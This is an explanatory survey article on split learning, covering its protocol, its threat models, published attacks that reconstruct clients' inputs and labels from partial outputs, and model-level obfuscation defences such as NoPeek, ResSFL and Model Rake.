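# Secure Aggregation in Split Learning: What It Adds to Model-Level Obfuscation and Compression

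## What is split learning, and what does each party see?

Split learning is a way to train one neural network on data that its owners cannot or will not share. The first layers run on the data owners' machines (the clients), and the remaining layers run on a server. The clients keep their raw records and send the server only the intermediate numbers their layers produce. Gupta and Raskar (2018) introduced the method in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* for fields such as health care and finance, where a single institution often has too few labelled records and too little computing power to train a good model alone.

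Split learning is usually compared with federated learning, in which every client trains a full copy of the model and sends its updated parameters to a server. Split learning needs much less computation on the client. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) reports an image-classification test with 100 clients in which each client performed about 0.15 trillion arithmetic operations, against 29.4 trillion for federated learning. Split learning used more network traffic than federated learning with 100 clients (6 gigabytes per client against 3), but less with 500 (1.2 against 2.4).

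### One training step

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer uses adjustable weights to turn one list of numbers into another, and training changes the weights so that the final output gets closer to the right answer. Split learning cuts the chain at one layer, called the cut layer, which leaves two functions. The client part f turns a record x into a partial output f(x), and the server part g turns that into a prediction g(f(x)). Papers also call the partial output an activation, an embedding or smashed data.

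In a small network, every message can be computed by hand. In this example, a record has two measurements, x = (2, 1), and its label (the right answer) is 1. The client part has two units: one adds the measurements and the other takes half their difference. The server part replaces any negative output with zero, multiplies the two outputs by 0.2 and 0.4 respectively, and adds the results. In the basic arrangement, where the server may know the labels, one step runs as follows.

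1. The client runs its forward pass and gets f(x) = (2 + 1, (2 − 1)/2) = (3, 0.5).
2. The client sends the partial output (3, 0.5) and the label 1. The server reads both.
3. The server runs its own forward pass and predicts 0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.
4. The server computes the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is. With half the squared error as the loss, that is ½ × (0.8 − 1)² = 0.02.
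5. The server works backwards from the loss to the gradient, which tells how fast the loss changes as each number grows. For the server's own weights the gradient is (−0.6, −0.1), so with a step size of 0.1 they rise to 0.26 and 0.41. For the partial output it is (−0.04, −0.08), the error of −0.2 times each of the old weights. The server sends this second gradient back, and the client reads it.
6. The client multiplies the returned gradient by its own measurements and updates its four weights, from 1, 1, 0.5 and −0.5 to 1.008, 1.004, 0.516 and −0.492.

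The same record now gives a prediction of about 1.007, up from 0.8. The position of the cut doesn't affect the arithmetic, because the chain rule of calculus lets each side compute its own gradients from what its neighbour passes on. Gupta and Raskar prove that split training matches ordinary training if the starting weights and the order of the data are the same. In their experiments, accuracy was 92.43% against 92.45% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and 57.1% for both methods on the much larger ImageNet.

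The server never received x or the client's weights. That protection is weak in the toy network, since anyone who knew the four weights could solve two equations to recover (2, 1) from (3, 0.5). A real server does not have the weights, but Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, reconstructed images from partial outputs without them. The server also usually knows the structure of the client's layers. In Gupta and Raskar's protocol, the server sends the clients the description of their layers.

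Training handles records in batches. With B records in a batch and a cut layer of width d, the client sends B × d numbers and gets B × d gradient numbers back. The server receives a separate row for each record. Training also passes over the data many times, so the server collects a new partial output for each record on every pass, computed with slightly different client weights.

### Keeping the labels with the client

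The basic arrangement gives the server the label, such as a diagnosis or a loan default, which may be the most sensitive item in a record. Gupta and Raskar avoid this with a U-shaped variant, in which the client also holds the network's last layers. The network is h(g(f(x))), where the client runs the head f and the tail h, and the server runs only the middle part g. The client sends f(x), and the server returns g(f(x)). The client then finishes the prediction, computes the loss against its own label and sends back the gradient at the server's output. The server uses that gradient to update g and returns the gradient at the cut layer, which the client uses to update f.

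| Message | Sender | Reader | Labels at the server | U-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial output f(x) | Client | Server | Yes | Yes |
| Label | Client | Server | Yes, unless the server already has it | No |
| Server's output g(f(x)) | Server | Client | No | Yes |
| Gradient at the server's output | Client | Server | No | Yes |
| Gradient at the cut layer | Server | Client | Yes | Yes |

The server in a U-shaped split works with partial outputs and gradients and never receives inputs, labels or the final loss. *LightSplit* (2026) adopts this variant as more realistic and harder for a server that tries to reconstruct data. The server may still be able to infer the labels. Zhu and colleagues recovered more than 98% of them on CIFAR-10 in this variant.

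The variant matters most for language models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* that the labels are the input text shifted by one position, so a client that shares its labels also shares its documents. They say the variant doubles communication, because data crosses the network twice in each direction. That figure fits language models, whose layers mostly have the same width, but in other networks the extra traffic depends on the width of the layer at the second cut.

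### Vertical and horizontal splits

When there are several clients, what each party sees depends on how the data is divided among them. *Data Distribution in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a post by NIST, the US standards institute, and the UK government, describes the data as a table. A horizontal split gives each party some of the rows, and a vertical split gives each party some of the columns.

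Two hospitals that record the same measurements for different patients have a horizontal split. Each hospital holds complete records for its own patients, so each patient has only one partial output, from one hospital. In Gupta and Raskar's original scheme, the clients take turns, each fetching the latest client weights before it starts. Later schemes let clients train in parallel, and some occasionally average the client parts of the model.

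In a vertical split, each party holds different columns of data about the same people. *PBM-VFL* (Tran, Castiglia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank with transactions, a hospital with medical records and an insurer with accident reports, which together want to predict their customers' credit scores. None of them can compute the prediction alone. Each runs its own client part of the model on its own columns, and the server receives several partial outputs for each person. Most papers on this setting call it vertical federated learning. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) notes that it is the same as vertical split learning when the part that combines the partial outputs has trainable weights.

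The toy network shows why addition comes naturally here. Let the bank hold the 2 and the hospital the 1. The weights that act on the bank's number are 1 and 0.5, so the bank computes f1(x1) = 2 × (1, 0.5) = (2, 1). The weights that act on the hospital's number are 1 and −0.5, so the hospital computes f2(x2) = 1 × (1, −0.5) = (1, −0.5). The sum is (3, 0.5), which is the partial output that a single client with both numbers would have sent. The server needs only this sum to carry on. For M clients the network has the form

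g(f1(x1) + ... + fM(xM)),

which is the form that Tran and colleagues train, with the labels at the server. Each client part can be a deep network of its own, provided that all of them produce lists of the same length. The backward pass is simple too. The gradient with respect to a sum is the same for every term in it, so the server sends one gradient, here (−0.04, −0.08), to the bank and the hospital alike.

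Summing partial outputs does not work for the two hospitals. Suppose one patient's partial output is (3, 0.5) and the other's is (1, 2). The server cannot compute either patient's prediction from the sum of these outputs, (4, 2.5). The hospitals can usefully sum their weight updates, since they train the same f, but the server still needs each partial output separately.

Even in the vertical case, the clients' partial outputs do not have to be added together. Vepakomma and colleagues, whose example pairs a radiology centre with a pathology laboratory, concatenated them, or joined them end to end. Ceballos, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *SplitNN-driven Vertical Partitioning*, compared five ways of merging: concatenation, sum, average, maximum and product. They single out the sum and the average as compatible with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the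 clients' total and nothing else about their values. They describe secure aggregation as an extra layer of security on top of the obfuscation the models provide, but do not say how much it adds.

Summing the clients' outputs instead of concatenating them seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Summing reached 77% and 83% on two of the three financial datasets, where concatenation reached 76% and 82%. On the third, a credit-risk dataset, summing fell to 77% against 83% for concatenation, but averaging reached 82%. An average is the sum divided by the number of clients, so the gap probably reflects the scale of the numbers or chance in training more than any loss of information. Little loss is also expected in general because, if the server's first operation on the concatenated list is a layer of weighted sums, each client can apply its own share of those weights before sending, and the server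 can add up the results.

The parties in a vertical split must match their records before they can train, usually with private set intersection, a protocol for finding the identifiers that several lists share. According to NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, this matching may leak the number of matching rows or even their contents, and protecting the partial outputs later does not undo that leak. The parties must also keep cooperating after training. In an example from *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an insurer assesses an applicant by sending the person's identifier to a healthcare centre and a maker of wearable devices, which return partial outputs. The insurer acts as the server and knows whose record is being used, what the prediction is for, and every partial output. Each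 contributor sees only its own data and partial output and, during training, the gradient sent back to it.

### Honest-but-curious, colluding and malicious parties

An honest-but-curious, or semi-honest, party follows the protocol but tries to infer private data from everything it sees. A malicious party may depart from the protocol. For instance, a server may send back false gradients to steer the client's layers, or a client may plant a hidden trigger in its partial outputs. Parties collude when they pool what they have seen. In *SoK*, a survey of how cryptography and added noise work together, Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026) treat collusion as separate from honesty, so parties of either kind may collude, and each protocol has a stated limit on how many colluding parties it can tolerate.

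Suppose that secure aggregation shows the server only (3, 0.5), the sum of the bank's and the hospital's partial outputs. If the bank tells the server its own partial output, (2, 1), the server can subtract it to get the hospital's, (1, −0.5), even though everyone followed the protocol. Tran and colleagues assume that no parties collude. Jin, Rachuri and colleagues (2026), in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning*, split the server's role across three machines run by separate organisations, and their protocol tolerates one machine leaking everything it sees.

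From here on, the adversary is an honest-but-curious party, acting alone or in collusion. Malicious parties raise other problems, such as sabotage of the model, and require other defences. Jin and colleagues justify assuming honest-but-curious parties by arguing that participating organisations would lose more from legal action and damage to their reputation than they could gain by breaking the protocol. This is plausible for a bank under contract but less so for an anonymous phone user. An honest-but-curious party can still use outside knowledge. In Zhu and colleagues' attack, the server follows the protocol but has a public dataset that resembles the client's.

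### Three kinds of protection

In model-level obfuscation, the client changes its part of the model, or how it trains that part, so that less private information can be recovered from the partial output it sends. Cryptographic protection, which includes secure aggregation, leaves the information in that output unchanged but prevents the server from reading it. Differential privacy, the standard tool for limiting what a released result reveals, adds randomness so that what the parties see depends only slightly on any one record.

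Capano and colleagues call the cryptographic goal "input confidentiality" and the goal for released results "output privacy". Achieving one does not guarantee the other. According to NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a model trained under perfect encryption can still reveal its training data, including whole images and pieces of text. In a vertical split, results also start being released long before the model is finished. Tran and colleagues point out that the server learns a separate sum for every record in every batch, whereas in horizontal federated learning it learns one total over many records.

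## What can a curious server infer from an unprotected partial output?

A server that follows the protocol can often reconstruct the client's inputs, and sometimes the labels, from unprotected partial outputs. How well this works depends mainly on what the server knows about the client's layers and data, and on how many layers come before the cut.

The server can work in two ways. One is to search: it guesses an input, runs the guess through a copy of the client's layers, and adjusts the guess until the result matches the partial output it received. Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, write this as finding the guess x̃ that minimises

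L(f(x̃), z) + λR(x̃),

where z is the partial output, L measures the mismatch, R penalises implausible inputs such as speckled images, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The other way is to train a decoder, a network that takes a partial output and returns an input directly.

Both are much easier if the server has the client's weights. Without them, a perfect match is weak evidence. In the toy network above, the measurements (2, 1) produced the partial output (3, 0.5). A client whose two units passed on the measurements unchanged would send the same partial output for a record of (3, 0.5), so the server needs further information to tell these cases apart.

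### Training a stand-in for the client's layers

The attack that Zhu and colleagues published in 2023, called SDAR, gets this information from the server's own layers and from a public dataset. Earlier passive attacks had worked mostly on unusually wide networks with few layers at the client. In SDAR, the server has labelled images of the same kind as the client's, but none of the client's own images. It knows the structure of the client's layers but not their weights, and it cannot feed test inputs to them. After each ordinary training step, the server does some extra work:

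1. It passes a batch of its own images through a stand-in for the client part, and then through its real part g. It updates the stand-in to improve the predictions and leaves g unchanged. Because g has learned to work with the client's real layers, this pushes the stand-in towards similar partial outputs.
2. It trains a decoder to turn the stand-in's partial outputs back into the images they came from. The server has those images, so it can measure the error.
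3. It applies the decoder to the client's partial outputs.

These steps alone failed. The stand-in learned to classify the server's images, but its partial outputs differed from the client's, so the decoder could reconstruct only the server's images. Zhu and colleagues therefore added two discriminators, which are networks that learn to tell real examples from imitations. One compares the stand-in's partial outputs with the client's. The other compares the decoder's reconstructions of the client's images with real images from the public dataset. With s for the stand-in, r for the decoder, x′ and y′ for one of the server's images and its label, and z for a partial output from the client, the server minimises

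- for the stand-in: prediction loss of g(s(x′)) against y′ + λ₁ × (penalty if the first discriminator detects s(x′) as an imitation)
- for the decoder: squared error between r(s(x′)) and x′ + λ₂ × (penalty if the second discriminator detects r(z) as a reconstruction).

Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on four datasets of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and STL-10) and two 20-layer networks. The client held four to seven of the network's nine blocks, or 9 to 15 layers. The table gives the mean squared error per pixel on CIFAR-10 for one of the networks, ResNet-20, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. PCAT is a similar attack without discriminators. UnSplit searches for the client's weights and inputs together, without using public data.

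| Blocks at the client | SDAR | PCAT | UnSplit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0084 | 0.0237 | 0.0667 |
| 5 | 0.0118 | 0.0337 | 0.0673 |
| 6 | 0.0140 | 0.0382 | 0.0679 |
| 7 | 0.0212 | 0.0568 | 0.0663 |

An error of 0.0212 means that a pixel was typically off by about 15% of the brightness range, and the images were still recognisable. UnSplit's images were unrecognisable at every cut. Removing SDAR's first discriminator raised its error at the deepest cut to 0.0579, while removing the second raised it only to 0.0234. SDAR's images were only slightly worse than those from feature-space hijacking, an attack from *Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020). In that attack, the server departs from the protocol and sends forged gradients that make the client's layers easy to invert.

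### How the cut and the server's knowledge change the result

A deeper cut makes reconstruction harder because each block discards some detail. Moving from four client blocks to seven multiplied SDAR's error by 2.5. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by He and colleagues that also found much poorer reconstruction at greater depth. But depth did not stop the attack. With nine client blocks, the most Zhu and colleagues tested, the server had only 650 parameters, yet the error was still falling when training ended. Wider layers produce longer partial outputs, which hold more information about the input, and SDAR did better against them in almost every configuration.

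The server did not need much public data. With a dataset one-twentieth the size of the client's, the error at seven blocks rose from 0.0212 to 0.0297. The error rose somewhat more, from 0.0220 to 0.0329, when the server's dataset lacked ten of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that the server does not need to know the structure of the client's layers, since the error rose only to 0.0258 when the stand-in had a different structure. This was a mild test, because the stand-in was the client's own network without its skip connections (links that let data bypass a layer), so its structure was still close to the client's. Every attack in their comparison needed some knowledge of either the data or the model, and they leave open whether a server with neither could succeed.

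### Inferring labels

In a U-shaped split, the client keeps the labels but sends back a gradient that depends on them. Suppose the client's tail in the toy network only computes the loss. The server's output was 0.8. The client returns a gradient of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 if the label is 1 and 0.8 if the label is 0, so the server can infer the label from the gradient's sign.

A real tail has layers whose weights the server does not know, so the server has to infer the labels indirectly. Liu and colleagues' survey of language-model fine-tuning describes attacks that separate the labels by the size of the gradients or by the distances and similarities between them. UnSplit instead builds a substitute tail, computes the gradient that each possible label would produce, and picks the label whose gradient is closest to the real one. Khan and Michalas (2025) point out in *Oops!... They Stole it Again* that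 prediction involves no gradients, so these methods work only during training.

Information can also leak from the server to the clients. In a vertical split where the server holds the labels, it sends a gradient to every client, and *LightSplit* notes that gradients at the cut layer can reveal training labels. A curious client, such as a bank, could therefore learn something about labels it was never meant to see.

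The server can infer labels from partial outputs without seeing any gradients. Training tends to make the partial outputs of records with the same label more alike, because the later layers have to separate the classes. The server can cluster the partial outputs, and one example with a known label may then be enough to label a whole cluster.

In SDAR, the server also trains a second stand-in, for the client's tail, on its own labelled images. It replaces some of the labels with random ones to keep the stand-in from memorising its small set of examples. It then runs the client's partial outputs through g and the substitute tail to predict the labels. Zhu and colleagues recovered nearly all the CIFAR-10 labels this way. The attack was less accurate on datasets with more classes. With seven client blocks and ResNet-20, it correctly labelled 74% of CIFAR-100 images and 37% of Tiny ImageNet images,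 compared with 1% and 0.5% for random guessing. The server had trained g on these same images, which probably helped.

The figures may somewhat overstate what a server could infer, because Zhu and colleagues tried several settings for each dataset and network in the U-shaped tests and kept the best. A real server could also try them all, but it would have no private labels to check which had worked.

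### The dispute over language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding, and the client's layers then compute one list per token to send to the server. The server can recover a token exactly from a slightly wrong guess at its embedding, if the guess is still closer to that embedding than to any other token's. With images, slightly wrong guesses at the pixels leave a blur.

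The server also starts with more knowledge. Clients usually fine-tune a pretrained model (train it further) on their own text, and that model is often publicly available. The server then knows the starting weights but not the client's current ones. *Gradient Mirage* (2026) calls the difference between the two the "fine-tuning gap" and treats a server with this knowledge as the realistic case.

In *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?*, Yao and Li found that a server in this position usually fails to recover the client's text. They adapted the UnSplit attack to text. The server starts its copy of the client's layers from the pretrained weights, adjusts the guessed embeddings and the copied weights in turn until the copy's output matches the partial output, and then picks the token nearest to each embedding. With one layer of GPT-2, a small language model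 from 2019, at the client, the attack recovered 82.57% of tokens in the first training step, when the client's weights were still the public pretrained ones, but only 0.415% in the second. For five larger models, it recovered between 12% and 44% of tokens in the first step and less than 3% in the second. With four GPT-2 layers at the client, it failed even in the first step. Yao and Li conclude that split learning can keep text private during fine-tuning if clients use public data for the first step.

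Fan and Wang (2026) found evidence for the opposite in *What Does the Server See?*, which studied split inference, where a client runs the first blocks of a trained model on its prompts and sends the partial outputs to the server. Their server knows the client's weights, so it adjusts only the guessed embeddings. The attack is otherwise much like Yao and Li's. With five blocks at the client, the attack recovered more than 98% of the tokens in general questions and in patients' messages to doctors for every Qwen3 model they tested, and between 92% and 99% for the Falcon3 models.

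Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, removed the assumption that the attacker knows the client's current weights. They fine-tuned GPT-2 with six of its twelve layers at the client and gave the attacker only the public weights of those layers and 32 public passages. The attacker

1. runs the public passages through the public layers and fits a linear map from partial outputs back to embeddings;
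2. uses the map to list the 32 likeliest tokens at each position in the private text; and
3. rebuilds the text from left to right, keeping the two versions whose recomputed partial outputs fit best.

The attack recovered 94.20% of tokens. The attacker observed the traffic but didn't have the server's layers or labels, so a curious server would know at least as much as the attacker did.

| Experiment | Layers at the client | Weights known to the attacker | Length of texts | Tokens recovered |
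|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and Li, first step | GPT-2, 1 of 12 | Current | Up to 1,024 tokens | 82.57% |
| Yao and Li, second step | GPT-2, 1 of 12 | One step old | Up to 1,024 tokens | 0.415% |
| Politis and Pappas | GPT-2, 6 of 12 | From before fine-tuning | 32 tokens | 94.20% |
| Fan and Wang, general questions | Qwen3-8B, first 5 blocks | Current | 36 tokens on average | 99.31% |

The depth of the cut cannot explain the disagreement, since the attacks that succeeded faced more client layers than the one that failed. The fine-tuning gap does not explain it well either. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, a companion study by Politis and Pappas (2026), giving the attacker the client's fine-tuned weights raised recovery only from 94.20% to 94.81%. They fine-tuned on just 128 short passages, so the gap may be wider after longer training. But Yao and Li's attack collapsed after a single step, and at their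 learning rate one step changes each weight by only about 0.000005.

Yao and Li's follow-up tests point to two better explanations. One is dropout, which sets random parts of a layer's output to zero during training. When they switched it off, recovery in the second step went back above 80%. Dropout is normally off after training, so it gives no protection in split inference. The other is text length. Recovery was above 80% for texts of 128 tokens and below 1% for texts of 256. Fan and Wang's prompts averaged 36 tokens in one dataset and 112 in the other, within the range where even Yao and Li's attack worked.

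Yao and Li also blame layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's numbers, because they say the server lacks the averages the client has built up from its data. This is doubtful, because standard layer normalisation computes its averages from each input and stores none.

What a server can recover also depends on the attack, so one failed attack is weak evidence that the text is safe. A server may know that its clients ask medical questions without knowing what any one patient asked. Yao and Li therefore go too far when they rule out trained decoders by assumption, arguing that a server with text similar to the client's has already breached its privacy. Politis and Pappas needed only 32 public passages, although these came from the same collection of Wikipedia articles as the private ones. Fan and Wang compared several attacks on the same model and found that a network trained to predict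 tokens from partial outputs recovered about 43%, while their own search recovered more than 99%.

Yao and Li found that larger models leaked less, while Fan and Wang found that they tended to leak more. Whether the server already has the client's weights probably explains the difference, since a server that has to work them out has more to guess in a larger model.

Researchers also disagree about whether different texts can produce the same partial output. Yao and Li argue that they can, while Fan and Wang cite a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different token sequences almost surely produce different outputs. If the proof holds, an exact partial output determines the text, but a given attack may still fail to find it. The proof does not give Fan and Wang's attack the guarantee of exact recovery they claim, because the attack searches over arbitrary embeddings, not just real token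 sequences, and can stop at a wrong answer.

On balance, an unprotected partial output from a language model should be treated as readable when the texts are short and the server knows the client's weights or a close approximation of them. It is less clear whether this holds for long texts during training with dropout on, because the main 2026 experiments did not test that case.

Deeper cuts reduce leakage from language models, but slowly. Politis and Pappas recovered 97.39% of tokens with three client layers and 94.20% with six. Fan and Wang set half of each partial output to zero, a weak defence that makes the differences between cut depths easier to see. They found that recovery on general questions fell from 98.9% with two client blocks to 69.8% with seven.

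During training, the returned gradients add to the leak. The label at each position is the next token, so the gradient there points towards that token. When Politis and Pappas let the attacker draw half of its candidates from the gradients, it recovered 97.38% of tokens instead of 94.20%. The share of 32-token passages rebuilt without error rose much more, from 13.71% to 37.77%, because one wrong token is enough to exclude a passage from that share. Gradients from a different passage gave no improvement.

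How much the server can recover also depends on the type of text. In their companion study, Politis and Pappas used a simpler attack, a linear map without the left-to-right search, and recovered 63% of tokens from Wikipedia text, 65% from source code and 100% from clinical notes. The notes were synthetic and followed a fixed template, so the 100% figure can't be applied to real medical records, but it suggests that standard forms and other repetitive documents are especially easy to reconstruct.

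## How much does model-level obfuscation protect?

Model-level obfuscation can make reconstruction much harder, often with little loss of accuracy. But no method described here has been proven to limit what a server can learn, and stronger attacks have undone part of the protection that some methods first showed.

The methods differ in what the client alters. Mixing texts with decoys serves the same purpose as model-level obfuscation and faces the same objections, but it is not strictly model-level because it leaves the client's layers unchanged.

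| Mechanism | What the client alters |
|---|---|
| Penalising dependence between inputs and partial outputs | Model |
| Training against a simulated attacker | Model |
| Dividing records between two client models | Model |
| Switching client weights on and off at random | Model |
| Removing signal that the task does not need | Partial outputs |
| Mixing private texts with decoys | Inputs, partial outputs and gradients |

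### Penalising leakage during training

The oldest approach adds a penalty for leakage to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + α × leakage

The privacy weight α sets how much accuracy the client gives up for less leakage. Suppose training could end at either of two client models. Model A has a prediction loss of 0.30 and a leakage of 0.80, while Model B has a loss of 0.50 and a leakage of 0.40. At α = 0.25, the totals (prediction loss plus α times leakage) are 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B, so training favours A. At α = 1, they are 1.10 and 0.90, so training favours B. The totals are equal, at 0.70, when α = 0.5.

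Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *NoPeek*, used distance correlation as the measure of leakage. It tells how closely the distances between partial outputs follow the distances between the inputs. For each batch, the client tabulates the distance between every two inputs and between every two partial outputs, then centres both tables so that each row and column averages zero. If Aᵢⱼ and Bᵢⱼ are the entries of the centred tables, the squared distance correlation is

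ΣAᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(ΣAᵢⱼ² × ΣBᵢⱼ²).

The result is 1 if the partial outputs are enlarged or rotated copies of the inputs. Over a whole population, it is 0 only if the partial outputs are statistically independent of the inputs. Training cannot bring it to 0, because partial outputs that reveal nothing about the records cannot help predict their labels. A low value does not rule out reconstruction, because a client could scramble its inputs so that nearby inputs end up far apart, and anyone who worked out the scrambling could reverse it.

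Vepakomma and colleagues reported that the penalty prevented image reconstruction while classification remained accurate. Li, Rakin and colleagues later tested the penalty in *ResSFL* (2022) against four decoders of increasing size, using CIFAR-100 and an 11-layer image network with two layers at the client. The server knew the client's current weights and trained its decoders on separate images of the same kind. The errors below are mean squared errors per pixel, so higher values mean better protection.

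| Privacy weight α | Accuracy | Error, smallest decoder | Error, best of four decoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 68.5% | Not reported | 0.005 |
| 1.0 | 63.6% | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| 1.5 | 63.2% | 0.036 | 0.014 |
| 2.0 | 62.1% | 0.051 | 0.019 |

Raising the weight α from 1 to 2 lowered accuracy by another 1.5 points and roughly doubled the best decoder's error. The smallest decoder's error more than tripled. Anyone who tested only the smallest decoder would have overestimated the protection at α = 2 by a factor of almost three.

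Li and colleagues counted an error of 0.02 as adequate resistance, but the penalty never reached that target. The target is also lenient, because Zhu and colleagues' attack produced recognisable images at an error of 0.0212. The two errors appear comparable, since Li and colleagues' signal-to-noise figures are consistent with the brightness scale from 0 to 1 that Zhu and colleagues used.

Li and colleagues' own method, ResSFL, replaces the fixed statistic with a simulated attacker. The client trains a decoder r alongside its layers f, and the loss becomes

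prediction loss of g(f(x)) against y + λ × similarity between r(f(x)) and x,

where λ is the privacy weight and the similarity is a standard score of how alike two images look. Each training step has two parts. The client first updates r to raise the similarity, as a real attacker would. The client and the server then update f and g to lower the total. The client also squeezes its partial outputs through a narrow layer, which leaves less room for detail.

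Training against a simulated attacker raises two practical problems. A weak simulated attacker gives little protection against a strong real one, but the strongest decoder tested needed more than three times as much arithmetic as the client's own layers. Resistance also builds up slowly, so a server that stores the partial outputs can attack those from the first passes. Li and colleagues therefore have a powerful client or an outside party train resistant layers in advance on other data. The clients then fine-tune those layers against a small decoder.

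With layers prepared on CIFAR-10, the network reached 67.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, one point below the undefended network. The best decoder's error rose from 0.005 to 0.050, or from about 7% to 22% of the brightness range. The result depended heavily on the data. Layers prepared on CIFAR-100 gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10, where the error was 0.005. On photographs of faces, the error was 0.021 and accuracy fell by 17 points. *Unraveling Elevated Data Leakage in Split Learning for Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2025) later combined "self-attacking" with dropout to defend an image generator.

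### Removing what the task does not need

A partial output usually contains more information than the server needs for its prediction. In *Unsupervised Information Obfuscation for Split Inference of Neural Networks*, Samragh, Triastcyn and colleagues (2021) remove the excess just before the client sends the output. Their method protects the records a client submits to a trained model, not the training data.

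The method starts from the server's first layer of weighted sums, a matrix W. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into independent directions, measures how strongly each direction in the partial output affects the layer's result. The client can delete every direction that has no effect without changing the prediction. It can then delete the directions that have a weak effect, which adds a small error.

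The toy network from the first section shows the strength and the limit of this idea. The record (2, 1) gave the partial output (3, 0.5) and a prediction of 0.8. Only the part of (3, 0.5) that lies along the direction of the server's weights, (0.2, 0.4), affects the prediction. That part is (0.8, 1.6), which gives the same prediction, 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.8. If the client sends (0.8, 1.6) instead, a server that knows the client's weights can no longer solve for both measurements. But with these weights, the prediction always equals 0.4 times the first measurement as long as both units' outputs are positive, so the server can still compute the first measurement exactly, though it learns nothing about the second.

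Samragh and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs. They trained a network to detect smiles, kept a single direction of the partial output, and trained new attack networks on the result. The attack networks became much worse at inferring gender, make-up and lipstick, but could still detect high cheekbones and open mouths because both go with smiling. A network trained specifically to hide gender did so but still revealed make-up and lipstick. The test was demanding because the attacker knew both parts of the model, the training data and the obfuscation method. However, it measured only the inference of single attributes, not the reconstruction of whole images.

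### Making the client's function uncertain

Two methods from 2025 try to keep the server from learning which function produced a given partial output.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Rake*, designed theirs for vertical splits. Each client trains two models and uses a private rule to assign every record permanently to one of them. The loss is

prediction loss + 0.6 × similarity between the two models' outputs − 0.4 × similarity among outputs of the same model,

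where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two partial outputs, summed over pairs. Training thus pushes the two models' outputs in different directions.

The defense addresses model stealing. The server submits records whose contents it knows, collects the client's partial outputs and trains a surrogate, a copy of the client's model, to reproduce them. It can then use the surrogate to reconstruct private records. This server can do more than the one in Zhu and colleagues' attack, which could not feed test inputs to the client. A single surrogate fitted to two very different models ends up between them and resembles neither.

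Zhang and colleagues tested the defence with four clients on tabular data. "Stolen" accuracy is the accuracy of the server's layers when run on surrogates. In the last column, the server knew about the defence and trained two surrogates, but did not know how the clients had divided their records.

| Dataset | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, defended | Stolen, undefended | Stolen, defended | Stolen, informed server |
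|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover (7 classes) | 80.41% | 80.34% | 78.99% | 36.87% | 33.32% |
| Particle physics (2 classes) | 79.97% | 79.57% | 79.84% | 52.78% | 51.03% |
| Rice types (2 classes) | 98.98% | 98.85% | 98.72% | 53.63% | 58.83% |
| Bank customers (2 classes) | 86.72% | 86.69% | 86.29% | 48.66% | 57.02% |

The reconstruction results on the forest data show little about how well a working attack would do, even though the mean squared error rose from 0.027 to 15.87. Zhang and colleagues had scaled the numeric features to lie between 0 and 1, so guessing 0.5 for every one of them would give an error of at most 0.25. An error of 15.87 means that the attack broke down and produced values far outside the possible range.

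The informed server's attack may also have been weaker than it could have been. The loss separates the two models' outputs, which should make it easier for the server to sort the outputs into two groups and fit a surrogate to each.

A year later, a team with the same first author defeated the defence. *Stealing Split Learning Bottom Models by Recovering Embedding Geometry* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes VENOM, an attack by an honest-but-curious server. VENOM learns which partial outputs are close neighbours and trains a surrogate to preserve those neighbourhoods, as well as matching their individual values. A defence cannot easily destroy this structure, because the server's layers rely on similar records having similar partial outputs. According to a summary of the paper on the site Paper Notes, the stolen model's accuracy against Model Rake on CIFAR-10 rose from 12.84% with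 the standard attack to 52.58% with VENOM, compared with 61.78% for the genuine model. These figures measure model theft, not record reconstruction, but the reconstruction attack on Model Rake starts from a stolen model.

The other 2025 method is probabilistic masking, which Wang, Wu and colleagues designed for horizontal splits (*Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking*, 2025). The client keeps its weights w frozen at their starting values and learns a score s for each weight instead.

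1. The client converts each score into a probability θ between 0 and 1.
2. It draws a mask M, which keeps each weight with probability θ and otherwise sets it to zero.
3. It computes its partial outputs with the surviving weights and sends them to the server.
4. It uses the returned gradient to update the scores, treating the random draw as if it were a smooth function.

In the toy network, a mask that removed the second of the four weights would change the partial output for (2, 1) from (3, 0.5) to (2, 0.5). After several steps, each client draws a new mask and sends it to the server, which takes one bit per weight. The server averages the masks to get the probabilities for the next round.

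With CIFAR-100 divided among 100 clients, the method reached 51.02% accuracy, compared with 51.39% without a defence. Adding enough noise to stop the reconstruction attack reduced accuracy to 38.87%. The attack searched for inputs that would reproduce the observed partial outputs and gradients. Wang and colleagues report that masking protected the images about as well as the noise did, but they show the reconstructions as pictures, so the protection is hard to compare with that of other methods.

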